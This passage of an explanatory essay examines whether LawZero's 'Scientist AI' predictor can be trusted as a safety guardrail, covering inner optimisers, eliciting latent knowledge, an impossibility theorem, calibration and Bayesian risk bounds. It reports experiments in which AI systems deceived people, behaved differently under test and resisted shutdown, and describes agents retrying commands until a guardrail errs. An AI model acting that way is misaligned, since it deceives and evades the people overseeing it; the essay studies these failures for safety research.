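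Another safeguard is to have the system ask for help when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action its human demonstrator might take. If it gives three possible actions probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, there is a 20% chance that it asks the demonstrator what to do instead of acting. The requests soon become rare. LawZero's scaffold can similarly withhold an answer when the predictor is too uncertain.

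### A corrupted target

Suppose the exact posterior gives an action a 60% chance of causing harm, but an inner optimiser reports 0.5% so that the guardrail lets the action through. The network has missed its training target, and further training should push its answer back towards 60%. Now suppose hostile theories have so much weight that the posterior itself is 0.5%. A network that reports 0.5% then matches its training target, and more computing power would only make it match that bad answer more closely.

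LawZero's claim that its system becomes safer with more computing power therefore holds only if the posterior it approaches is itself safe. A corrupted posterior can't be detected from the mathematics, because in the 2026 safety argument the system's probability of causing harm is calculated from that same posterior. Bengio and colleagues address this by assuming that the prior and the data are neutral, serving as "purely epistemic inputs", and they mention that someone might engineer either one to steer the system towards harm. They also assume that the exact posterior would be safe to use with the guardrail.

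The neutrality requirement clearly excludes a prior that somebody has tampered with, but it is less clear whether it excludes Christiano's case, in which hostile theories gain weight without any tampering, because they are short. On Wyeth's original view, such a prior would be purely epistemic, and the system would be right to follow it. Assuming that the posterior is safe does exclude the case, but somebody would have to find evidence for that assumption.

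The 2025 paper is more optimistic and claims that the prior will favour honest theories without hidden agendas. This is plausible, since a hidden agenda usually takes extra words to describe. Christiano's argument is a reason to check the claim, because in his example the agenda follows from a short description of a world and doesn't have to be described separately.

### Evidence from trained models

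The 2019 paper on inner optimisers by Hubinger and colleagues is theoretical and deliberately gives no experimental examples. They believed that the systems of the time did not contain dangerous inner optimisers, but warned that it would be hard to tell whether a system had one, because researchers can't read most of what a network does and have no precise definition of an optimiser.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited experiments in which more recent AI systems deceived people, behaved differently when they recognised a test, or resisted being shut down before completing their objectives. Their 2025 paper cites evidence that models become more prone to deception as developers use more computing power to train them. This undermines any hope that greater capability alone will remove unwanted goals. But as with the incidents of 2026, researchers can't tell from a finished model's behaviour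 which stage of training produced it.

A better experiment would compare two copies of one network, only one of them further trained by reward. Researchers would put both in the same situations, such as a task that can be completed only by lying, and count how often each one lied. The counts would still need interpretation, because a text-trained model that lies may be continuing a story about a liar, and a small change to the story might stop it. If the model had a goal of its own, its lies should serve the same end in many stories. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with reward-trained models, which might still be predictors that have settled on a particular character, or might have become agents. They consider the first possibility plausible but uncertain.

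Work on combining prediction with reward suggests that a harmless predictor can't reliably restrain an agent built from it. Developers often reward a model for good results while penalising it for departing from the probabilities of its text-trained version. If that version gives an action a 1 in 1,000 chance, an agent that always takes the action incurs a penalty of about 10 bits. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the text-trained version is a Bayesian predictor of a trustworthy person's actions. An uncertain predictor must give some probability to actions that the person would never take, so the penalty for a bad action can be small.

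None of this evidence bears directly on the Scientist AI, which would learn neither by reward nor by continuing human text. If text-trained models had few goals of their own, that would be mildly encouraging, because they too learn by prediction without reward. If they lied often, the cause might be imitation, which LawZero's rewritten data are meant to prevent. A more direct test would be to train a small network on LawZero's objective, using questions varied enough to make internal search useful, and then examine what the search is for. Researchers could give the network questions on which a false answer would bring about some outcome, and check whether its errors consistently favoured that outcome.

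## Can we know that the predictor reports what it believes?

A predictor without goals could still give answers that differ from what it has worked out. To predict what a security camera will show, a network may have to represent a theft that the footage hides. Whether it mentions the theft when asked depends on its training. The problem of training an AI to report such things honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Here, a network "knows" or "believes" something if it represents it internally and relies on that representation to make predictions.

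"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a plan for operating the locks and alarms, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then tries many plans and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video could look good because someone has replaced the diamond with a fake. The predictor may foresee this, so its developers would like to ask it, "Is the diamond still there?"

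They therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on cases so simple that human examiners can always tell from the video what happened. This training could produce either of two reporters:

- **The honest reporter** finds out where the predictor's calculations place the diamond, and translates that into human terms.
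- **The simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what an examiner would conclude from watching it.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Honest reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the camera, clumsily | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

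Only the first three situations occur in training. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same score. If the examiners made mistakes, the simulator would score higher because it would copy those mistakes. For example, if 10 of 1,000 labels were wrong, the simulator would score 1,000 and the honest reporter 990.

The simulator has learned to answer a slightly different question, much as a network might learn "generally accepted" in place of "true", and it doesn't need a hidden goal to do this. In the vault this is enough to cause a theft, because the search tries plans until one gets a good answer, and a plan that ends with a perfect fake gets one.

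### Asking harder questions

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible case in which the method would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, because they want a method that works in the worst case.

The builder might ask a person to operate the vault and try to fool the examiners, then treat the operator's account as the correct answer. Suppose the camera has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, while the examiner thinks of only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this examiner gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates an examiner who checks for all hundred flaws gets it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

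AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring knowledge through science. A future program might predict how proteins fold long before another could explain why they fold that way, so examiners might never catch up with the predictor using reasonable resources. The builder could instead search for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and ask them to adopt it. But that picture might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond.

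Christiano and colleagues conclude that better training data are not enough and that training also needs some built-in preference for honest reporters. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which is to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. A simulator could still pass this test by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that an examiner would consider possible. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* said that every training strategy its researchers had thought of failed in the worst case, but that such failures might not arise in practice.

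### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this informal game into mathematics. They use causal influence diagrams, which show facts, decisions and scores as points joined by arrows. An arrow into a decision shows what information is available when someone or something makes it. For the vault, the diagram would contain:

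- *Y*, whether the diamond is there, with arrows to the video and to a laser scan;
- *D*, the reporter's answer, with arrows from the video and the scan;
- *E*, the examiner's verdict, with an arrow from the video only, because examiners can't interpret the scan;
- *U*, the training score, with arrows from *D* and *E*.

The diagram has no arrow from *Y* to *U* because the examiners can't see the diamond itself, so its presence can affect the score only through their verdict. The diagram can also represent a change in conditions, such as thieves starting to use perfect fakes.

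The paper distinguishes the real world from the system's internal model of it. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y* in the real world. It is honest if the system's own model makes *y* the most likely value, given what the system observes:

P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every other value *ŷ*.

If the reporter's model gives a 98% chance that the diamond is gone, the honest answer is "gone", even if the diamond is there. This sense of honesty is closer to the everyday one than to LawZero's.

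Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer. The proof uses an earlier result that a system which performs almost perfectly under every change of conditions must have an almost correct causal model. Once the model's error is small enough, the system gives the true answer more than half the probability, so that answer is its best guess. Correct feedback can therefore reward honesty during training. The remaining difficulty is whether the system stays honest under new conditions.

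Mistakes by the examiners matter if the system can learn to predict them. If they mark 5% of cases wrongly at random, the true answer still matches their verdict 95% of the time. But suppose they always mistake a certain hologram for the diamond, even though the laser scan reveals it. Then the system scores best by answering "there" whenever the hologram appears. The paper proves that if training includes learnable mistakes like this, every system that scores as well as possible is a simulator.

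The impossibility theorem concerns examiners who make no mistakes in training. It has three premises:

- The training score depends on whether the system's answer matches the examiners' best guess.
- The examiners are always right under the training conditions but would be wrong under some other conditions.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that perform perfectly in training.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that training may produce a simulator instead of an honest system. To prove this, they compare a score for giving the answer most likely to be true with a score for matching the examiner. The examiner is always right in training, so the same answers maximise both scores. A system that maximises agreement with the examiner under all conditions therefore performs perfectly in training, and a training method that is indifferent between equally good performers may select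 it. When thieves begin to use perfect fakes that fool the examiner, this system says that the diamond is there.

The paper calls a method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could output either one. The proof is short because it follows almost immediately from this definition that the method might output the simulator. The useful result is that no amount of correct feedback can eliminate the simulator if training leaves out the cases that would fool the examiners. The theorem covers only indifferent methods, although the abstract states more broadly that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent.

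The paper also makes the problem easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the developers and the system share the same concepts and that every question is unambiguous. The simulator can still arise under these assumptions, so it doesn't depend on the breaker's case of a world model that contains no diamonds. The results on learnable mistakes and on when honesty coincides with truthfulness also assume that answers don't affect the world, which excludes cases like the bank forecast, but the impossibility theorem doesn't need that assumption.

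The paper also considers systems that give one answer, whereas LawZero's predictor gives a probability. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but applying it requires observing the outcome. If nobody finds out that the diamond is fake, an honest reporter could give a 2% chance that the real one is there and a simulator could give 97%, and no score would distinguish them.

### LawZero's partial answer

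Friedl and colleagues say their descriptions and results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. In LawZero's 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues claim to have solved part of the ELK problem. Their system states its latent variables in ordinary language, so a user can ask about them directly. Because the Explainer's statements affect the final prediction, a false explanation should make predictions worse.

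Suppose that a jeweller later examines the stone from the vault, and the training data include the report. The jeweller reports "glass" with probability 95% if the stone is fake and 1% if it is real. A predictor that gives "the stone is fake" a probability of 90% expects a report of "glass" with probability

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 86%.

A predictor that has worked this out but states only 5% for "the stone is fake" would have to expect the report with probability

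0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

If the jeweller reports "glass", the false explanation has made the record about fifteen times less likely, and training penalises it. The predictor could try to avoid the penalty by ignoring its explanation and directly forecasting "glass" at 86%. But its stated probabilities would then contradict one another. LawZero's objective also penalises such contradictions, and an auditor could check for them.

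The penalty applies only if something in the data reveals the difference. If no jeweller examines the stone and the theft leaves no other trace, a false explanation of those records incurs no penalty. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. It might represent the fake only as a pattern of numbers, use that pattern for its quick answers, and never give "the stone is fake" as an explanation.

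They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because a dangerous inner optimiser would either reveal its plans in the explanations or need many coordinated errors, which they consider rare.

### Withholding without lying

Bengio (2025) makes a related argument in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He treats the predictor as a classifier that labels each statement true, false or unknown. Developers train it on statements whose truth is certain, such as proven theorems. As data and computing power grow, it should learn to recognise what can be deduced. At worst, it might learn to confirm only what humans could have deduced, and answer "unknown" to the rest even when it could work out the answer. According to the summary published with the talk, the predictor "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie."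 In the talk itself, Bengio makes this claim only for high-confidence answers, and only in the limit of growing data and computing power.

Future harms are usually uncertain, so Bengio proposes asking how probable they are instead of whether they will happen. "The posterior probability of a theft is between 90% and 95%" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false, even if nobody knows whether a theft will happen. Unless the system reports with confidence that the probability of harm is low, the guardrail can block the plan, so withheld knowledge would make the system less useful but not more dangerous.

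This is convincing for mathematics. People who check proofs carefully seldom accept false theorems, so a system that reported only what humans could prove would mostly answer "unknown" where it differed from an honest one. In the vault example, however, the examiners are confident and wrong. A simulator would copy them and confidently answer that the diamond is there, instead of answering "unknown".

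LawZero's defence is that this answer would differ from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for almost all the questions it will receive, and they prove that unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, then becomes rare. But errors that are rare among ordinary questions can still be the ones the vault's search finds, because it tries plan after plan and selects those that receive good answers, including any that do so by mistake. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such rare errors can remain after any finite amount of training, and that the network's hidden layers may hold deductions that never appear in its answers.

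The guarantee also assumes that "the diamond is there" has kept its meaning. When an audience member asked which part of the project might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of latent variables would drift. He suggested checking them against those of an ordinary language model. This could detect an unusual meaning but would be less likely to detect a simulator, because a language model also learns from what people say and might accept the fake too.

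### Do the two papers conflict?

Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both the impossibility paper and LawZero's safety argument. The two are compatible, since LawZero explicitly excludes the full ELK problem from its guarantees. It is harder to tell whether the theorem applies to the Scientist AI at all. Friedl and colleagues remark that it does, but give no separate argument.

LawZero's training does not use examiners to mark answers about latent variables. Its objective is supposed to have a single minimum, the Bayesian posterior. The honest reporter and the simulator give different probabilities for the perfect fake, so they can't both match the posterior. Training that reached this minimum would therefore distinguish between them, and one of the theorem's premises would fail.

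Suppose the data fit two readings of "the diamond is there" equally well. The statement has a 2% probability if it describes where the diamond is, and a 97% probability if it describes what an examiner would conclude. The posterior then favours whichever reading has the shorter description, because the prior halves a reading's weight for each extra bit.

| Which reading is shorter | Probability that the system gives to "the diamond is there" |
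|---|---|
| The diamond's location, by 10 bits | 2% |
| Neither | about 50% |
| The examiner's conclusion, by 10 bits | 97% |

So a preference for compact explanations can avoid the theorem's premise, but it helps only if the honest reading is the more compact one. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be, because they argue that one fact can explain many records. A reading based on the examiner's conclusion would also have to explain why a jeweller so often finds glass where an examiner saw a diamond.

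ARC's counterexample to rewarding variable answers covers cases where the simulator is much simpler and faster than the honest reporter. This might be true of the Scientist AI on some subjects, because it already needs a model of human opinion to explain what people say, and using that model to answer factual questions might add very little to the description. LawZero's argument is therefore weaker where almost the only evidence is what people believe than where facts have many consequences that people record.

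The middle row of the table suggests that Bayesian averaging may have an advantage the theorem doesn't cover. In the theorem, an indifferent training method outputs one system, which may be the simulator. A Bayesian average keeps both readings and gives an answer of about 50%, so any sensible guardrail would reject the plan. LawZero asks for this behaviour by requiring that the predictor not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data justify it. A trained network might not behave this way, since it could settle on one reading just as ordinary networks settle on one theory.

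The data could also reintroduce human or mechanical examiners. If LawZero's pipeline recorded "the diamond is there" as a fact whenever a camera showed a diamond, the camera would serve as the examiner, and the predictor would learn the camera's predictable mistakes.

The words "with certainty" allow for a weaker guarantee. The theorem establishes that a simulator is possible, and it would hold whether simulators emerged from one training run in a billion or from almost every run. LawZero claims only that a dangerous predictor is improbable, which could be true even if the theorem applied in full.

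However, LawZero's argument that danger is improbable does not fit the simulator well. In his talk, Bengio compares dangerous agency to winning at the board game Go. If 1 move in 100 is good, a player who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of making 100 good moves in a row. Being wrong about 100 fake diamonds would be just as unlikely if each error were an independent accident with a 1 in 100 chance. But a simulator gets all 100 wrong because it has learned one simple rule.

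Bengio and colleagues reply that a drift in meaning is dangerous only if it is coordinated towards a particular harm, and that a simulator's mistakes aren't coordinated towards theft. This is true of the predictor alone, but in the vault example the search provides the coordination if it can find the predictor's mistakes. A claim of "high probability" therefore needs evidence about how often training produces simulators, which neither paper provides. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on whether honesty learned on easy questions extends to hard ones.

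### Reading beliefs from a model's internals

The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour. Developers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Developers collect activations on questions whose answers they know, train the probe to separate true statements from false ones, and then apply it to new questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues extend the work of Christiano and colleagues, looking for patterns in activations that point to the truth even when the model's answer is misleading or false. They use models with hidden knowledge to test whether a probe can recover it.

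A probe faces the same ambiguity as a reporter. If developers train it only on the first three situations in the vault, it might detect either "the diamond is there" or "an examiner would think so", since the two agree on every example. A predictor that models both diamonds and examiners could well contain both patterns. To separate them, the developers would have to stage thefts with perfect fakes and label the examples using their own knowledge of the swap. This could work for tricks that people can devise, but it doesn't answer the breaker's objection about tricks that people can't understand.

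Friedl and colleagues also cite activation oracles, which are language models trained to explain another model's activations. An oracle could describe a belief even if the original network never states it, which is the part of the problem LawZero leaves open. But the oracle is itself a trained model, so its developers would need to know that its explanations match what the activations contain and don't just sound plausible.

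It is also unclear which patterns in the network count as beliefs. Some philosophers say a belief is an internal representation, while others define it by how it affects behaviour. A probe might find a pattern that matches the truth but plays no part in the network's predictions. Developers could test this by changing the pattern. If they reversed the pattern for "the stone is fake" and the predicted probability that the jeweller will report "glass" fell from 86% to almost nothing, the network must have been relying on that pattern.

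A probe that passed such tests could be used to check the Scientist AI. If the predictor's answer was that the diamond was there but the probe indicated a fake, the scaffold could withhold the answer and refer the case to a person. Training the network on the probe's readings would be riskier, because the network could improve its score by changing whatever the probe measures without becoming more honest. Developers who trained on one probe would need to keep another out of training to check the result.

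## What does good calibration show about honesty?

Comparing a predictor's answers with later events is much easier than reading beliefs from its activations. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run commands on its servers. A predictor first estimates each command's chance of destroying customer data, and a guardrail blocks any command rated above 2%. Over a year the predictor rates 10,000 commands at 1% each, so the guardrail lets them all through, and 100 of them destroy data. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on these commands, but it would be just as well calibrated if it had worked out in advance which 100 were harmful and left this out of its answers.

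A proper scoring rule penalises the omission. Under log loss, a harmful command rated at 1% costs −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and a harmless one costs about 0.01. The average is

0.01 × 4.605 + 0.99 × 0.01005 ≈ 0.056 nats.

A predictor that assigned a probability of 100% to the 100 harmful commands and 0% to the rest would have a log loss of zero. Training on log loss therefore pushes a predictor to use what it knows, which training for calibration alone would not do.

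The score is less useful to an auditor. A predictor with only the overall rate of harm to go on also scores 0.056, so the auditor can't tell from the score whether a predictor lacks information or is concealing it. To find out, the auditor would need a second forecaster that scored better on the same evidence.

Calibration tests can even favour a forecaster who withholds information. Suppose 100 commands have slightly different chances of failing, spread evenly between 40% and 60%, and a test compares each distinct forecast with the failure rate of the commands that received it. If a forecaster reports every chance exactly, each number is compared with a single outcome, and the average gap is about 49 points. If a forecaster answers 50% every time, that number is compared with the failure rate across all 100 commands, and the average gap is about 4 points. Grouping similar forecasts shrinks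 the difference, but according to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always giving the overall rate scored better than telling the truth on every calibration measure then known. The paper constructs a measure that avoids this.

When forecasts come one after another, a forecaster can also improve its calibration by giving probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose it gives 50% for 100 coin tosses and 54 land heads, so its calibration is slightly off. It could then give 50% to eight events that it knows won't happen, which makes 54 out of 108, exactly half. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes this kind of strategy. It proves that no calibration measure can make honesty exactly optimal in this setting while meeting two basic requirements, roughly that correct probabilities score well and clearly wrong ones score badly, though measures can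 come close.

### A hundred errors in a million answers

Scoring rules have a different weakness, because developers usually look at the average. Suppose a predictor answers a million questions and matches the posterior on all but 100. On those 100 the posterior probability of harm is 90%, and the predictor gives 0.1%. Each of these answers adds an expected loss of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.999) ≈ 5.9 nats.

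That is a very large error, but 100 of them raise the average over a million questions by only 0.0006.

A calibration test could miss them too. Suppose the predictor also gives 0.1% on another 99,900 questions where the posterior is 0.01%. About 10 of those events will happen, along with about 90 of the critical ones, for a total of about 100 in 100,000, which matches the 0.1% forecast. The overstated risks add less than 0.0001 to the average loss.

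In the 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues respond by requiring that safety questions carry a minimum share, τₛ, of the weight in training (Requirement 5.17). The guardrail uses these questions to assess the harm that releasing an answer might cause. Suppose 1,000 of the million questions are safety questions, including the 100 critical ones. With equal weights, they would together carry 0.1% of the total weight. If τₛ is 10% and that share is spread evenly among them, the same errors raise the average loss by 0.059, a hundred times as much as before.

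But the minimum applies to safety questions as a group, and the group has to include every question whose released answer could change the probability of harm. For a widely used system, this group would be very large. If it contained a million questions and had a 10% share, errors on the 100 critical ones would raise the average by only 0.00006. Even a 100% share would bring the increase back only to 0.0006. Developers could give the critical questions extra weight if they knew which ones they were, but nobody may have thought of the most dangerous question.

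More weight also helps only if the training objective penalizes the error. Nobody can look up the exact posterior for a question about a hypothetical release, so the objective can penalize a wrong answer only when it conflicts with the data or with the predictor's other answers. Bengio and colleagues let the designer choose τₛ. For errors that remain, they rely on their argument that coordinated errors are rare.

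### Epistemic caution

Average error treats a harmless mistake in the same way as a confident denial of danger. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a property called epistemic caution, which concerns only confident answers. For a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, an answer Q fails if the posterior Pₙ does not support its confidence:

- Q is above 1 − ρ/2, but Pₙ is below 1 − ρ; or
- Q is below ρ/2, but Pₙ is above ρ.

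With ρ = 0.1, an answer below 5% counts as a failure if the posterior is above 10%. A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the questions it receives falls to zero as training continues.

At any given stage of training, the choice of ρ affects which answers count as failures. If the posterior is 90% and the predictor answers 6%, that is not a failure at ρ = 0.1, because 6% doesn't count as confident. But a guardrail that blocks actions only when the answer is above 10% would still let the action through. Anyone testing that guardrail should use ρ = 0.2, where answers below 10% count as confident.

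Proposition 4.14 states that the Scientist AI will have this property. It depends on Assumption 4.13, which is that both a margin δₜ and the share of deployment questions on which the predictor misses the posterior by more than δₜ shrink to zero as training time *t* increases.

In any failure, the answer and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2, which is 5 percentage points when ρ = 0.1. Once training has brought δₜ below ρ/2, every failure is therefore an error larger than δₜ. The proof assumes that the share of such errors goes to zero, so the share of failures does too.

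The proof is sound, but it assumes nearly everything it concludes, so it gives doubters no new reason to believe that a network will approach the posterior on real questions.

The result also concerns a share of questions and doesn't guarantee anything about any particular one. If one answer in a million fails, a guardrail that answers a billion questions a year will fail about a thousand times a year. Bengio and colleagues compare the remaining failures to the way a well-established scientific theory breaks down when experiments reach untested conditions.

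An agent that keeps rewriting a command until the guardrail accepts it would encounter such failures unusually often, like the search in the vault example. The paper defines the distribution of questions by the dataset and the way the system is used, and holds it fixed as training continues. But an agent that looks for one network's mistakes will ask different questions when a better-trained network replaces that one. The assumption would have to hold for those questions too.

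Bengio and colleagues also propose leaving a margin for error. If the guardrail should accept only risks below 1%, and the predictor's answers are usually within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior, the guardrail can accept only answers below 0.6%. With errors of up to 2 points, no answer would be low enough, so the guardrail would have to refuse everything. If people would accept no more than a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster, the error would have to be smaller than one in a million too.

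### Three gaps between an answer and the world

Suppose the agent is about to delete an old folder. The predictor puts the chance of losing customer data at 0.5%. The exact posterior is 3%. The true chance is 40% because the company's backups stopped working last week, but no record of this reached the predictor. Developers had tested the predictor only on commands written by people, and it had done well on those.

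| Gap | In the example | What might narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the answer and the posterior | 0.5% and 3% | More computation and better training |
| Between the posterior and the truth | 3% and 40% | More relevant data or a better prior |
| Between test questions and deployment questions | Commands written by people and commands written by an agent | Tests drawn from real use and deliberate searches for failures |

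LawZero's definition of honesty concerns only the first row. A predictor that answered 3% would be honest in this sense, but badly calibrated if the failed backups affected many commands. So neither good nor poor calibration proves whether a predictor is honest. Errors can even cancel out, so a network that departed from the posterior and happened to answer 40% would look better in an audit than the honest one.

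The 2026 safety argument measures danger relative to the posterior, so its theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The posterior does supply a target for every question, and they argue that this makes getting from training to deployment a problem of optimisation. But the network has been trained on only some of those questions, and an auditor can check even fewer.

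### A bound on the true risk

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), tries to address the 40%. It examines whether a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. The paper considers a set of theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Most of the theories could give a wrong estimate of harm, but the highest estimate in the set can never be lower than the correct one.

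Real theories are not equally plausible, so the paper weights them by the posterior. Suppose there are three theories about the folder:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The folder holds temporary copies | 97% | 0.1% |
| Another program still uses it | 2.5% | 2% |
| It holds the only copy of the data | 0.5% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the deletion. The paper's first rule (Proposition 3.3) instead multiplies each theory's weight by its chance of harm and uses the theory with the largest product. Here that is the third theory, which gives a 90% chance of harm, so the rule blocks the deletion.

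The rule works once the true theory has more weight than any other. Write *w* for a theory's weight and *h* for its chance of harm, with * for the true theory and *c* for the cautious theory that the rule picks. Then

*w*\* × *h*꜀ ≥ *w*꜀ × *h*꜀ ≥ *w*\* × *h*\*.

The first step holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the second holds because the rule picked the largest product. Dividing by *w*\* shows that *h*꜀ is at least *h*\*, so the true risk is no higher than the estimate. The true theory will eventually gain the largest weight if the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source. But the proposition doesn't specify how much data this takes, and the paper calls the assumption of independent draws unrealistic.

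A second rule (Proposition 4.5) does not need that assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior, so the guardrail can ignore theories with very little weight and take the highest risk among the rest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated risk is at least as high as the true risk.

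In the folder example, the guardrail's risk estimate depends heavily on α. When α is 10%, the guardrail includes only the first theory, and the estimate is 0.1%. At 1%, it also includes the second, and the estimate is 2%. At 0.1%, it includes all three, and the estimate is 90%.

The guarantee can require an extremely small α. If each bit halves the prior and the true theory takes 30 bits to describe, its prior is about one in a billion. For 95% confidence, α would then have to be below about one in 20 billion, and a realistic theory of the world would take far more than 30 bits. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so someone would have to guess a safe value for α. A smaller α allows less plausible theories to block an action. A theory that predicts no danger can't lower this estimate, as it could lower an average, but one that predicts danger from every action can stop the system from doing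 anything.

Bengio and colleagues tested how much reward this caution gives up in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten levers for up to 25 turns to earn high rewards, but any reward above a set limit caused an explosion and ended the game. They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. With α near zero, the second rule rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, the rule rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. The first rule was about as cautious as the second with a low α.

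Accurately predicting the risk of each step doesn't make a long series of steps safe. In another test, a guardrail that knew the true probabilities still had many explosions when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%, because 25 actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Both rules require the system to consider the true theory and give it a prior above zero. The paper shows what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, for instance that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30%. As the tosses continue, the system keeps switching between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. More data can't fix this, because neither theory is right.

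The second rule has an advantage in cases like the vault with the fake diamond. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. While the recording system works, both fit the data equally well, so evidence can't favour the first. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and uses the higher of their risk estimates. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, which a prediction based only on recorded harm would miss.

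These bounds concern the difference between the posterior and the truth, and assume someone can compute the posterior exactly. A neural network would only estimate it. One open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to correct for the network's errors, including loopholes that an agent might learn to exploit.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Researchers can compare a language model's confidence with its results, though they can't measure how far its answers lie from an ideal posterior. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, all settled after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would give 0.25, and the paper puts the best human forecasters at 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. It also puts those forecasters'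 average calibration error at 3 to 5 points, and suggests that the models are particularly weak at judging uncertainty.

Newer tests also show large differences in calibration between models. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker on 104 matches that could not have been in their training data. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to judge a writer's age. For five of them, answers given with higher confidence were either no more likely to be right or less likely. Average confidence varied reliably from model to model, so a stated confidence of 90% was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. This was one narrow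 task, and the models might do better on others.

Several experiments suggest that training by reward is one cause of overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same data in different ways. Training it to assign high probability to correct answers (log-loss training) gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and training on preferred answers made calibration worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a milder effect. Reinforcement learning made models about 3% more accurate than log-loss training did, but left their confidence near 100%, almost where it had started.

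A likely reason is that many rewards depend only on whether the final answer is correct. A model then gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it states 60% or 99% confidence, so it gains nothing by expressing doubt. Developers can partly restore calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trained models to state a wide range of well-calibrated confidence levels, then used reinforcement learning that took confidence into account. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

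A model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to what it has worked out. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model could give the same answer several times with different confidence figures. Researchers can instead measure confidence by asking a question repeatedly and counting how often the answers have the same meaning. If seven answers in ten name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) used this measure and found that nearly all the models it tested that were trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Later training with rewards could destroy this calibration.

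These results support LawZero's choice to train on prediction and avoid reward. The support is limited because the test questions had answers people could check, and a model could be calibrated on all of them while denying one important danger. The evidence on models before reward training is also mixed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that every base model it tested had an average calibration error above 30 points on mathematics, mostly from overconfidence, and that reinforcement learning made the overconfidence worse.

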